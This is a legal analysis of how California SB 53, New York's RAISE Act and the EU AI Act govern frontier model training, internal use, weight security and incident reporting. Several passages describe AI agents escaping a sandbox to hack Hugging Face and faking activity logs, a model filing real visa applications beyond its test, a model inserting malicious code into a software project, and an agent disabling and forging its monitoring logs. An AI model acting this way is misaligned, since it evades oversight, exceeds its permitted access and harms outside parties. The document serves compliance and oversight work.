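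In the account screening case, the model reviews European customers' accounts and suspends those it suspects of fraud. All staff and servers are in the United States. A wrongly suspended customer loses a service they have paid for, and the model probably processed their personal data to reach the decision. The use therefore appears to affect the rights of people in the Union, which matches the Commission's example. It also falls outside the recital's exemption, so the Commission wouldn't need to rely on "always".

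The company could still argue in court that it has not placed the model on the market, since no customer can use it, but that argument would be a poor basis for planning. If all the customers were companies, the effect on individuals' rights would be less direct, and the Commission might have to show that the screening was essential to the service. A check that every new customer must pass before getting access would probably count as essential.

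Depending on its purpose, a system that judges individuals can also fall into the Act's separate high-risk category. Wilson Sonsini notes that the 2026 amendments postponed that category's main requirements, so the developer could have to meet the model duties now and the high-risk duties later for the same screening tool.

### What the Code asks once a model is covered

For signatories, the Code of Practice treats internal use as a normal part of the model's risk assessment. Its glossary defines use of a model to include use by the signatory as well as by others.

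Measure 7.1 requires the Model Report to describe how the company has used the model and expects it to be used, including in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. If the company uses versions that differ from the ones it sells, it must describe how their risks and safeguards differ. A company that gives its researchers a copy without the usual refusals would therefore have to describe that copy in the report. This is useful to the AI Office because customers and outside researchers can't examine the copy themselves.

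Under Measure 7.3, the six-month development plan in the Model Report must also cover the use of other AI models to improve the reported model. The AI Office can therefore receive some information about internal models even on the narrow reading. If a lab sells model A in Europe and plans to use an unreleased model B to improve it, the lab should say so in A's report, although B has no report of its own. The AI Office would learn of B's role, but not necessarily how dangerous B is.

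Appendix 1.3 of the Code lists the ability to automate AI research and development among the sources of systemic risk, and Recital 110 of the Act mentions risks from models that train other models. A signatory with a covered internal model would have to evaluate it for this ability, and the result would matter most for a model that the company uses to build its successors. Leading developers already run tests of this kind. Anthropic's 2025 policy, for instance, set a threshold at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher.

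Under the broad reading, market placement would also happen earlier. Suppose the company gives the agent to its Paris engineers on 12 April and sells the model to European customers on 1 July. If the April rollout counts as placement, the Model Report is due by 12 April, and the company must have appointed its EU representative before then. Keeping the agent out of Paris until July would delay that team's use by eleven weeks but give the company time to finish the report.

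## Covering training, testing and storage before any use

A model can be trained for months and stored on a company's servers for years without anyone using it for work. California and New York require large developers to address the risks of this period in their frameworks, but neither requires a report when a training run starts. The EU AI Act excludes most of this period, while the EU's Code of Practice asks signatories to manage risk from the start of training.

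### Development and storage in the state laws

California and New York both define catastrophic risk as risk from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. Development can create such a risk if, for example, a model learns to hack during reinforcement learning, escapes its test environment and attacks a hospital network. Storage can create one if a thief copies the weights and uses them to help make a biological weapon. Either could happen even if the company had never used the model.

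The definition doesn't impose a duty by itself. Both legislatures declared that safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care in their development and deployment", but only in the opening findings and statements of intent. The binding sections contain no duty of care, so a developer's obligations before use come mainly from its own framework.

The framework must explain how a large developer tests for dangerous capabilities and responds to them. Neither law specifies when during training the tests must take place, so a framework can schedule them all for the end. The developer must review risks and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy the model or use it extensively inside the company, but not when deciding whether to start training. However, it must run any test that its framework promises, even if it never releases the model.

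The regular summaries that developers send to California and New York probably don't cover training. They concern catastrophic risk from "internal use", and the definition of catastrophic risk lists use separately from development. Testing a model to measure its abilities is also better seen as development. But once staff use a half-trained copy for other work, such as filtering data for a different model, the developer should treat that as internal use.

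### What a large developer describes and what it files

| Stage | What the framework must describe | What the developer must file or publish |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a run | Nothing about the particular run | New York disclosure statement, unless a current one is on file |
| Training and testing | Capability thresholds, assessments and mitigations | Nothing when the run starts, continues or ends |
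| Storage | Cybersecurity for unreleased weights | Nothing |
| Any stage | How the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents | An incident report, if one occurs |

State officials may not know that a model exists until the company reports on its internal use or deploys it. New York's disclosure statement doesn't list models, so it doesn't fill this gap. A developer below the $500 million revenue threshold can train and store a frontier model without telling anyone how it protects the weights.

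### Securing unreleased weights

The seventh framework item in both states covers cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". A framework should therefore address insiders as well as outside hackers, including an engineer who copies the weights to a personal drive or alters them to plant a hidden behaviour.

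"Unreleased" refers to the weights, so the item should still apply after a developer starts selling access through an API.

It is less clear whether the item covers a half-trained model. Both laws define a model weight as a parameter "in a frontier model", and a copy saved at 6×10^25 operations has not yet passed the threshold for one. But a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts the run, which suggests an unfinished model can count. A developer can avoid the question by protecting every saved copy the same way, starting with the first, which should add little expense because the same servers will hold the later copies.

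New York requires developers to describe these practices "in detail", which could help a thief if a developer took the requirement literally. But the redaction clause in the New York State Legislature's text covers frameworks as well as transparency reports, so developers can withhold such details, as they can in California.

The EU Code, which Samwald and colleagues drafted, contains more specific security commitments. A signatory first sets a "Security Goal", which specifies the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders, and then adopts measures to meet that goal. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the aim is to prevent unauthorised release, access and theft throughout the model's life. The measures for unreleased weights include a register of every place they are stored, limits on copying, protection in transit and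 in storage, and control of physical access. A signatory can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and can phase in protection as the model becomes more capable.

The Code exempts a model from its security commitment while it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. A new model will often qualify early in its training run. If it overtakes the best downloadable model in the second month, the commitment applies from then on. The developer needs the protection in place beforehand, because an intruder who got into the servers in the first month could otherwise wait and steal the more capable model. Neither state law has this exemption.

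### What the EU AI Act excludes

Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before it is placed on the market or put into service. Pistillo reads this as consistent with the Act's general scope, because both make the Act apply from that point onwards.

Pistillo notes that it remains unclear whether the exclusion covers every stage from planning to safety training, or only some. The word "any" favours the wider reading, and nothing in the sentence suggests that the exclusion weakens as development gets more expensive.

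Article 3(63) excludes research models and prototypes from the definition of a general-purpose model until they reach the market. A lab with an unfinished model can therefore argue both that Article 2(8) puts its work outside the Act and that the model isn't yet a general-purpose model, which would mean it can't be one with systemic risk.

These arguments matter mainly for a new pretraining run, because the European Commission counts a later version of a model already on sale in Europe as the same model. They also fail once a company's internal use counts as placing the model on the market.

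The duty to notify the Commission is a clear exception to these exclusions because it can arise before training starts. On a literal reading of Article 3(63), there would be no general-purpose model to notify the Commission about at that point, but the drafters evidently expected some consequences for a model still in development.

### What the Code asks for during development

Under Measure 1.2, signatories assess and mitigate systemic risk continuously throughout a model's life cycle. During training, this mostly means lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points that the signatory chooses and justifies in its framework. A trigger point might be a date, an amount of compute or a stage of development. The Code requires a full four-step process at least before the model is placed on the market, and again when certain changes require an updated Model Report. In this process,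 the signatory identifies the risks, analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable, and reduces them if they are not.

Measure 4.2 is stricter. A signatory will "only proceed with the development", sale or use of a model if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable.

Suppose a developer tests a new model after every 5×10^25 operations. At the second test, the model gives much better help with dangerous viruses than the developer's threshold allows. The developer can't continue without changes, but it may not have to end the run. Because the model has no users yet, the main dangers are theft, misuse by staff and escape from the test environment. If the developer gives fewer people access and isolates the servers, it could reasonably decide that further training is acceptable even though selling the model would not be.

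The threshold needs a safety margin because a test result describes the model only as it was on the day of the test. Signatories to the Code are expected to allow for capability improvements after an assessment, and a model in training may improve every day.

### When the life cycle begins

The Commission starts a model's life cycle at the large pretraining run and counts versions developed from that point on as the same model. Any smaller experimental runs before the large run, such as those a lab uses to choose a design, are not part of the life cycle.

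The Commission chose this broad approach because developers often derive one model from another, for example by training a small model on a large one's outputs or by merging two sets of weights. This makes it hard to decide where one model ends and another begins.

Its guidelines require technical documentation for each model "placed on the market", but risk assessment "for each model throughout its entire lifecycle". This difference is only weak support for the view that risk duties begin in training, because both passages concern providers, and the Act defines a provider partly by whether it places a model on the market.

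### Two ways to reconcile the Act and the Code

The conflict arises partly because a company can promise more in a voluntary code than the law demands. But the conflict is also in the Act itself, because the Code is supposed to show how to comply with Article 55, which covers systemic risks that stem from a model's development, and under Recital 114 providers should take measures along the entire life cycle.

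Pistillo separates whether the Act covers a model from what a provider must do before releasing a covered model. This makes the life-cycle duties easier to understand but leaves open when an unreleased model becomes covered, a question with two plausible answers.

On the **early reading**, the duties apply from the start of pretraining if the developer intends to place the model on the Union market. The notification rule supports this reading, since it treats a company planning a large run as a provider. Under the guidelines, companies that were training or planning a systemic-risk model in August 2025 "with a view to placing" it on the market were also expected to notify the Commission and cooperate with the AI Office. That passage dealt with the transition to the new rules, so it is only modest evidence about Article 55. The early reading also depends on intention, which is hard to prove,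 and a developer could leave its European plans undecided until the last month.

On the **release reading**, Article 55 applies only once the model is on the market, but the provider must then account for how it handled risk during development. The AI Office could ask what the developer tested at each stage, what it found and why it continued. This reading fits Article 2(8) and the definition of a provider better. But a provider cannot go back and assess a model continuously during a period that has ended, so a company that decided late to sell in Europe could be at fault for omissions made when it had no duty. It would be fairer to require a thorough assessment before release, without penalising the company for the earlier months.

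The release reading is probably the better interpretation of Article 55, with notification as an express exception. The Commission's guidelines are not clear on which reading is correct, but they place the start of a model's life cycle at pretraining, which suggests that the Commission has some sympathy for the early reading. The AI Office encourages close informal cooperation during training, so a developer can ask for its view then.

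The choice between the early and release readings makes little practical difference to a company that plans to sell in Europe, because it must do the assessments during training to have them ready at release. The choice matters more if the model never reaches the market or if the AI Office wants to intervene during a training run. The Office could argue under the early reading that the developer was already breaching Article 55, but under the release reading it would have to rely on cooperation, the notification rule or the developer's other models.

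### A model trained for six months and abandoned

Suppose a large developer with research teams in San Francisco and New York approves a new model on 4 January 2027. It has signed the Code and plans to sell the model worldwide. It also plans to use 3×10^26 operations, spread evenly over nine months. On 1 August it abandons the model after 2×10^26 operations because the model is hardly better than its predecessor. Only the people who trained and tested the model have had access to it.

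| Date in 2027 | Event | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January | Management approves the compute budget | EU notification due by 18 January |
| 1 February | Pretraining starts | The model's life cycle begins, in the Commission's view; New York disclosure statement must be on file by now at the latest |
| About 10 February | Training passes 10^25 operations | The model meets the EU presumption of systemic risk |
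| 15 February | Four weeks after a notification on 18 January | Last day to approve an EU framework, if the developer has none |
| About 1 May | Training passes 10^26 operations | The model is clearly a frontier model in both states |
| 1 August | The developer abandons the run | No transparency report or Model Report falls due |

**In California**, the developer had to have a framework throughout and follow it, which meant running any tests it included and protecting the weights as it described. The developer also had to report any critical safety incident and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It didn't have to file anything when the training run began or ended, and it probably had nothing to add to its regular summaries unless somebody used the model for other work.

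**In New York**, the developer had the same duties, and also had to file the disclosure statement and pay its share of the regulator's costs. The company doesn't have to file a new statement when it abandons the model, because its owners and contacts stay the same.

**In the EU**, the developer had to notify the Commission. On the early reading, it also had to assess and mitigate systemic risk from 1 February to 1 August. On the release reading, Article 55 never applied. As a signatory of the Code, the developer had still committed to Measures 1.2 and 4.2. The Commission fines breaches of the Act, not of the Code, but a signatory that ignored its commitments would find it harder to rely on the Code for its next model. The guidelines have no procedure for cancelling a notification, so a short letter to the AI Office would be sensible.

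Suppose the developer's published framework promised a test for hacking ability in April, and the team skipped it to save time. California's Attorney General could sue for a penalty, even though nobody outside the company had used the model. On the release reading, the Commission could not act on the missed test under Article 55. In this case the state laws, which require no report about the run, give a regulator more to enforce than the EU's longer list of safety duties.

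### After the run ends

Storing an abandoned model still carries risk. Its weights are unreleased, so the state frameworks still have to cover them. Under the Code, the security commitment lasts until the signatory publishes the weights or securely deletes them, unless a more capable model is available to download. Deletion ends the risk of theft, but the developer should first check whether an investigation or dispute is likely to require the weights as evidence.

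If the company resumes training the model in 2028, the Commission would treat the result as the same model, whose life cycle began on 1 February 2027. The original 2×10^26 operations would count towards its total, and the AI Office could ask about the first six months.

The company might instead use the abandoned model to write training examples for another model. If the examples aren't publicly accessible, the compute used to generate them counts towards the new model's total training compute, including the compute for examples the company discarded. Using the abandoned model this way would probably also be internal use under the state laws.

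The Code lists near misses involving a "similar model" among the reasons to update a Model Report, so a near miss during the abandoned run can affect models already on sale. If the abandoned model nearly escaped its test environment, for example, a signatory should check whether its current products could do the same, since they may have been trained in much the same way.

### What records should exist

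Neither state requires developers to keep training records, apart from the five-year rule for redacted material. The Code requires signatories to track their key decisions on systemic risk and to be able to compile them at the AI Office's request. Signatories must also keep detailed documents on the model, its evaluations and its safeguards for at least ten years after market placement. That period never starts if the model is abandoned before it reaches the market.

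The developer in this case should nevertheless have:

- the compute estimate from January, how it made the estimate, and the running total, which together show when the model passed each threshold
- the results of each test during training, with the date, the version tested, and who decided to continue and why
- a register of every stored copy of the weights, with access logs and proof of any deletion
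- each version of its frameworks, including the unredacted text
- the EU notification and the New York filing
- a dated note of the decision to abandon the run, covering the reasons, the markets it had planned for, and any use of the model outside training and testing

The note on use may be the most valuable of these. Whether a team used the model for a week to clean up some code could decide whether the developer owed either state a summary, and few people will remember two years later. A cautious developer would keep the whole file for ten years after abandoning the run or for as long as it keeps the weights, whichever is longer.

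## Deciding which incidents must be reported

Developers may have to report an incident within days even if it happened during a training run that regulators didn't know about. California and New York share one definition of a "critical safety incident", which applies whether or not the developer has released the model. The EU's definition of a "serious incident" covers more kinds of harm, but lawyers disagree about whether the duty to report one begins before a model is on the market.

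### The four state categories

Both state laws list four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gets into a frontier model's weights without authority, changes them or takes a copy, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury
- a frontier model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

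Only the deception category requires no harm. Theft of model weights or loss of control must be reported if it injures even one person. The catastrophic-risk category probably requires far more harm, because a catastrophic risk is defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage.

That leaves a gap for deliberate misuse. Suppose a customer uses a released model to plan a chemical attack that kills ten people. Nobody stole the weights, the model did what its user wanted, and it didn't deceive its developer, so the attack is reportable only if a catastrophic risk "materialised". The developer could conclude that it did because the attack might easily have killed hundreds, but the more natural reading requires harm on the statutory scale. The developer should report the attack anyway, since an unnecessary report has very little downside.

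Neither law defines "loss of control". An agent that breaks out of its test environment should qualify, while a chatbot that ignores an instruction probably shouldn't. A large developer's framework must describe how the company identifies critical safety incidents, so it is the place to specify which events count as loss of control.

### The exclusion for evaluations

The deception category excludes what a model does in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". So a lab doesn't have to report that a model tampered with its own monitor in a test built to elicit tampering. But if a model fakes its logs during a test of its chemistry knowledge, the exclusion doesn't apply, because that test wasn't designed to elicit deception. The three harm categories have no exclusion for evaluations.

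Some accounts of the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face make the exclusion sound wider. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. But OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, not testing whether they would deceive the company. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, around 1,200 agents found a message board that agents were secretly using, 700 joined the attack, and the agents faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs looks very much like deception aimed at the developer's monitoring.

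California nevertheless decided that the hack was not reportable. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold". The harm categories fit poorly because no deaths or injuries were reported. For the deception category, the state's best argument is that the agents' behaviour did not demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. That is debatable, because an autonomous cyberattack is one of the kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also did not publish their investigation until late August, after Snow had spoken. A developer shouldn't treat his answer as a general ruling on forged logs.

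Most unauthorised behaviour is further from meeting the definition. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case in which Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them. Nothing in Hoefer's account suggests an injury or an attempt to subvert Anthropic's monitoring, so SB 53 would not have required a report, but Anthropic told the government anyway.

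GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, recommends that reporting laws cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. California and New York already cover incidents at those stages. Their laws exclude more incidents by requiring harm than by limiting when an incident occurs, so adding near misses would change them more than adding stages would. California's Office of Emergency Services has defended a narrow law, telling Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. A wider duty would bring in many reports of minor incidents, and the office would need staff who could pick out the serious ones. The Governor of California's November recommendations nevertheless include expanding incident reporting.

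### Who reports to the states, and how fast

The California and New York statutes both require "a frontier developer" to report, whatever its revenue, although one passage in Davis Polk's summary mentions only large developers. Smaller developers face no penalty for failing to report. California also encourages reports about models below the compute threshold.

The state reporting forms have four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident was associated with internal use. Smaller developers don't have to file quarterly summaries, so the state may first learn of an unreleased model from the answer about internal use. Members of the public can also file reports, so a company attacked by a model could file its own.

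In California, the developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. Under the New York State Legislature's text, it has 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred or from learning enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. The developer should count from whichever comes first, because letting it pick the later moment would make the words about reasonable belief almost pointless.

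Suppose a security team finds forged logs from an internal agent at 4 p.m. on Friday 5 March 2027, and a committee confirms on 12 March that this is a critical safety incident. If the team had enough facts that Friday, New York's deadline is 4 p.m. on Monday 8 March, four days before the committee's decision. California's deadline is 20 March, or arguably 27 March if the incident counts as discovered only when the committee confirms it. A company covered by both laws needs someone who can classify an incident over a weekend. Its first report can be incomplete, because both states allow amended reports.

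If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, both states require the developer to disclose it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police. Neither law makes clear whether this replaces the ordinary report, so the developer should make both. The weight-theft category of critical safety incident applies only once somebody is hurt. It therefore does not trigger the 24-hour rule when a thief takes model weights and threatens to use them in an attack, though any sensible company would call the police anyway.

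California and New York can let developers follow a federal reporting standard instead, if it is substantially equivalent or stricter. When Davis Polk compared the two laws, no such standard existed. In October 2026, according to Hoefer, a White House task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents and put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the process. A developer using a federal standard accepted by New York would still have to send the state copies of its reports. California has no such requirement, but in both states a breach of the chosen federal standard would also break state law.

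### The EU's serious incident

Article 3(49) of the AI Act, as DLA Piper (2025) quotes it, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
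- serious harm to property or the environment

There is no minimum number of victims, so a chemical attack that killed ten people would qualify if the model contributed to it. DLA Piper notes that many of the terms are vague or undefined, and that industry has criticised them.

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of systemic-risk models to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", but it sets no deadline in days. The draft guidance that the European Commission (2025) published in September covers only the separate duty for high-risk systems. The Commission has also published a reporting template for general-purpose models. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

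The Code of Practice sets the deadlines, which run from the day the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. They apply even if the signatory only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that the model caused the harm.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
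| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

While an incident remains unresolved, the signatory updates its report at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days of resolution. The Code's cybersecurity category has no direct equivalent in Article 3(49), so a signatory may have to report a breach that the Act's definition would not cover.

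### Incidents before a model is on the market

Article 3(49) does not mention the stage of a model's life. Recital 115 refers to serious incidents caused by a model's "development or use", and the Code commits signatories to reporting throughout a model's life cycle. However, Article 2(8) excludes development before a model is placed on the market.

If an earlier version from the same pretraining run is already on sale in Europe, the company should report an incident involving the newer version, because the Commission counts both as one model. For a model from a new run, the Act's reporting duty probably begins only at release, though this is disputed. A company that has signed the Code should report under it in both cases.

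OpenAI's reporting has been mixed. It notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face hack, according to GovAI, although California required no report. KQED reports that the attack involved both GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model. Herbosch says OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. Herbosch thinks uncertainty about the duty's scope may partly explain this and argues for interpreting the duty according to its purpose. That approach would help with unreleased models, but it would have more difficulty overcoming the express exclusion in Article 2(8).

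Here is how the main triggers apply at each stage:

| Trigger | Training | Internal use | Outside testing | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State harm categories | Yes above 10^26 operations, unclear below | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| State deception category | Same, unless the evaluation was designed to elicit it | Yes | Yes, unless the test was designed to elicit it | Yes, but only if the model deceives its developer |
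| Serious incident under the AI Act | Disputed for a new model | Yes if the Act covers the use | Disputed for a new model | Yes |
| Serious incident under the Code | Yes for signatories | Yes for signatories | Yes for signatories | Yes for signatories |

### Stolen weights and no injury

Suppose a thief copies the weights of a model that was trained with 2×10^26 operations and that its developer has never released or used. If nobody is hurt, neither California nor New York requires an incident report. The theft also doesn't count as a catastrophic risk materialising, even if the weights cost more than $1 billion to produce, because the definition of catastrophic risk requires the model itself to do something, such as carry out a cyberattack.

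California's whistleblower chapter has its own definition of a critical safety incident, which includes weight theft that results in damage to, or loss of, property (AGORA, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025). That definition only identifies which employees the chapter protects and doesn't add to what the company must report.

If someone uses the stolen copy eight months later and a person is injured as a result, the theft becomes a critical safety incident. The time to report starts when the developer discovers the connection between the theft and the injury, so the developer should keep looking for signs that its model is in use elsewhere.

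A signatory of the EU Code has five days to report the theft of the weights. A company that hasn't signed could argue that it doesn't have to report under the Act because the model was not on the market. It could also argue that copying the weights did not seriously harm property because the company still has the original. This second argument is weaker if the weights were valuable mostly because they were secret.

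### An internal agent that disables its monitoring

In this case, engineers use an unreleased coding agent for ordinary work. The agent switches off the software that records its commands, then writes false entries to make the record look complete. Nobody is harmed, and no evaluation is under way.

The false log entries matter more than disabling the log because they are deceptive. An agent that openly turns off a slow logging tool and mentions it in its summary has subverted monitoring, but hardly by deception. When an agent forges entries, the remaining question in both states is whether the behaviour demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Neither law includes a method for judging that, and the agent's abilities and permissions are the best guide. If it can find and exploit software flaws, and can reach the internet or the model weights, the company should report the incident.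 If it is a weak model that can edit only one test folder, the company has a reasonable case for not reporting, and should write down its reasons that day.

The EU rules require less here. An event is a serious incident under the Act only if it leads to one of the outcomes in Article 3(49), and an agent that stays inside the company's systems has probably not caused a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code. The company might still have to update a Model Report. If the agent used the gap in the record to copy its own weights to an outside server, a signatory of the Code would have to report it within five days.

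### Harm to outsiders during an evaluator's test

In July 2026, a model being tested by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source software project. The institute reported no resulting harm. Suppose that in a similar test, the project accepts the code, a hospital installs it, and the code makes a machine fail, injuring a patient.

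Giving a model to an evaluator is not deployment under state law, but the duty to report incidents applies whether or not the model is deployed. If the model acted outside the limits its operators set, the injury probably makes this a loss of control, which the developer must report. The developer could argue that the evaluator lost control instead, but that argument is weak because the statutes refer only to "loss of control of a frontier model", with no mention of whose control.

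The evaluator has no duty to report under either state law, though it can file a report as a member of the public. The developer may not know about an incident until the evaluator tells it, and the evaluator may hold the only complete logs. The testing contract should therefore require the evaluator to notify the developer within hours and preserve its records.

Without the injury, state law would probably not require a report, because the deception category covers only deception against the developer, and a model that tricks a software project's volunteers has deceived outsiders. A report could be required if the model also hid its actions from the developer's monitoring.

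In the EU, the injury would be a serious incident if it amounted to serious harm to health, and a signatory would have 15 days to report it. If the malicious code also caused a serious cybersecurity breach, the deadline would be five days. Article 3(49) does not specify where the harm must occur, so it is unclear whether an injury in a British hospital counts. A signatory that sells the model in Europe would be wise to report it, since the same code could reach hospitals there.

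## Writing one framework that covers all three laws

A developer's safety framework has to address more than incident response in the EU, California and New York. Before writing the rest, the developer needs to know which laws apply to each thing it does with a model. The table assumes a large developer with staff in California and New York, and a model from a new pretraining run of 2×10^26 operations. "Covered" means at least one safety duty applies to the activity.

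| Activity | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Covered | Covered | Disputed, apart from the duty to notify |
| Weight storage | Covered | Covered | Disputed before EU release |
| Internal use | Covered | Covered | Disputed if staff in the EU use the model |
| Evaluator access | Covered, but no transparency report | Covered, but no transparency report | Disputed |
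| Release to partners outside the EU | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| EU release | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Developer modifies the model after EU release | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Another company modifies the model | Disputed | Disputed | Covered if it adds more than a third of the original compute |

The EU column is based on the view that Article 55 applies only once a model is on the market. If it applies earlier, a developer that plans from the start to sell in Europe would have the EU's risk-assessment duty in every row.

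The disputed cells matter less to signatories of the Code of Practice, which have already agreed to manage risk at every stage, than to a company such as Meta, which declined to sign, according to PPC Land.

### The gaps in each direction

California and New York require a framework to cover internal use, which EU law may not require for a model kept off the Union market. Both states also require the developer to publish the framework itself. Under the Code, a signatory gives the AI Office its full framework but publishes only a summary, and only as far as this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. A company that wrote its framework for the EU alone could therefore breach California law by publishing only a short, vague summary, even if the full version it gave the AI Office was excellent.

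The EU, in turn, covers smaller models, developers with little revenue and more kinds of harm than the two states do. The European Commission includes risks to fundamental rights among systemic risks, and the Code's examples include discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to democratic processes. Signatories must always assess "harmful manipulation", which means using a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers. A framework limited to the states' catastrophic risks could leave out the risk of a model helping to swing an election with personalised lies, since that might not kill anyone or destroy any property.

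### What the framework has to contain

The ten items in the state laws overlap heavily with the Code, based on a comparison of the texts from AGORA, the New York State Legislature, and Samwald and colleagues.

| Subject | California and New York | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | How the developer uses national and international standards and industry best practice | The framework itself must be state of the art |
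| Danger thresholds | How the developer defines and assesses them | Measurable tiers for four named risks, with at least one tier the model has not reached |
| Safeguards | How it applies them after an assessment | The safeguards it would need at each tier |
| Decisions | Review before deployment or extensive internal use | Criteria for deciding whether development, sale or use can proceed |
| Outsiders | How it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards | Whether and how governments and other outsiders influence its decisions |
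| Updates | Yearly review; reasons for material changes published within 30 days | Assessment at least every 12 months after market placement; a changelog for every update |
| Weight security | Protection of unreleased weights against insiders and outsiders | The attackers it intends to stop, and the measures against them |
| Incidents | How it identifies and responds to them | How it tracks, documents and reports them |
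| Governance | How it makes sure staff follow the framework | Who oversees, manages, supports and checks the handling of risk |
| Internal use | How it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, including a model that gets around oversight | No separate item, but the framework must take account of models in use |
| Testing during development | No schedule required | Trigger points for lighter tests, with reasons |
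| Forecasts | None required | When it expects a model to pass the highest tier reached so far |

For most rows, the developer can write one passage to the stricter standard. In the passage on updates, for example, the developer can commit to a changelog, a version number, delivery to the AI Office within five business days of approval, and publication with reasons within 30 days. The whole framework should meet New York's stricter standard of detail.

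Forecasts are harder to publish. A company might estimate a 60% chance of reaching its next cyber tier by October, which would interest competitors and investors. Neither California nor New York requires this estimate, so the company can omit it from the public text and include it in the unredacted framework it sends to the AI Office. One framework therefore usually means a master text and a shorter public version. Both should come from the same file, since separately edited copies will soon become inconsistent.

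METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows that a developer can combine most of this in one document. It draws mainly on the Code and marks which passages come from the Code, SB 53 or neither. Its imaginary developer begins assessing risk when pretraining starts, then runs lighter tests each time effective compute doubles and before it gives the model to new teams, adds tools or uses the model for significant internal operations.

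The developer could also use these triggers to decide when internal use needs a review. METR warns that the example is not a recommendation and may not fully comply with either set of rules, and the draft predates New York's amended law. A developer should therefore copy the structure but write its own commitments.

### Penalties and the cost of a promise

The states' penalties for breaking a framework extend to promises that the law never required the developer to make.

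| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who acts | Attorney General, in court | Attorney General, in court; DIGIT fines missing or false disclosure statements at $1,000 a day | European Commission |
| Breaking one's own framework | A violation in itself | A violation in itself | Not a separate offence, but evidence that the provider breached the Act |
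| Developers below $500 million in revenue | No civil penalty under the framework chapter | No penalty for the main duties | Same maximum |

The EU figures come from Article 101 of the AI Act, which also allows fines for giving the Commission misleading information or refusing it access to a model. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the EU maximum is $600 million. A state penalty would be tiny by comparison, although a public lawsuit over a broken safety promise could cost the company far more than the penalty.

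Neither state law explains how to count violations. Suppose a framework promises four separate tests before release and the company skips all of them for one model. If this counts as one violation, the maximum penalty is $1 million in each state. If it counts as four, the maximum is $4 million in California, and it could be $10 million in New York if a court treats three of them as "subsequent" violations. A framework with many specific promises therefore carries more legal risk than one with a few general promises, even if both describe the same safety work.

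It is also unclear whether California could enforce promises written for Europe. Suppose a company's single public framework commits it to testing every model for harmful manipulation, and it skips the test for a model it sells only in the United States. California's Attorney General could argue that the company broke its own framework. The company could reply that the statute defines a frontier AI framework as protocols for managing catastrophic risks, so the passage on manipulation is not part of it. That reply seems right, but it would be easier to make if the company had labelled the passage as applying only in the EU.

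A developer can amend its framework, so an ambitious one carries less legal risk than it first appears to, provided the developer changes a promise before breaking it.

### Three ways to organise the documents

The simplest design is **one framework at the widest scope**. Every commitment applies to every model above 10^25 operations, from pretraining onwards, and to every risk in the Code. Staff learn one set of rules and don't have to decide whether a model counts as European. But the developer increases its legal exposure in California and New York without gaining any legal benefit there, and its lawyers will push for softer wording to limit it. A framework full of "may" and "where appropriate" could then be too vague for New York and fall short of the state of the art that the Code requires.

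In a **common core with regional annexes**, the core contains the ten state items, the capability tiers and the rules on internal use. The EU annex adds harmful manipulation, fundamental rights, smaller models and the Model Report. The New York annex contains the 72-hour deadline and the disclosure statement, and the California annex contains the 15-day deadline and the anonymous reporting channel for employees. Illinois has also enacted a frontier law, according to AEI, so a company covered there can add an annex without rewriting the core.

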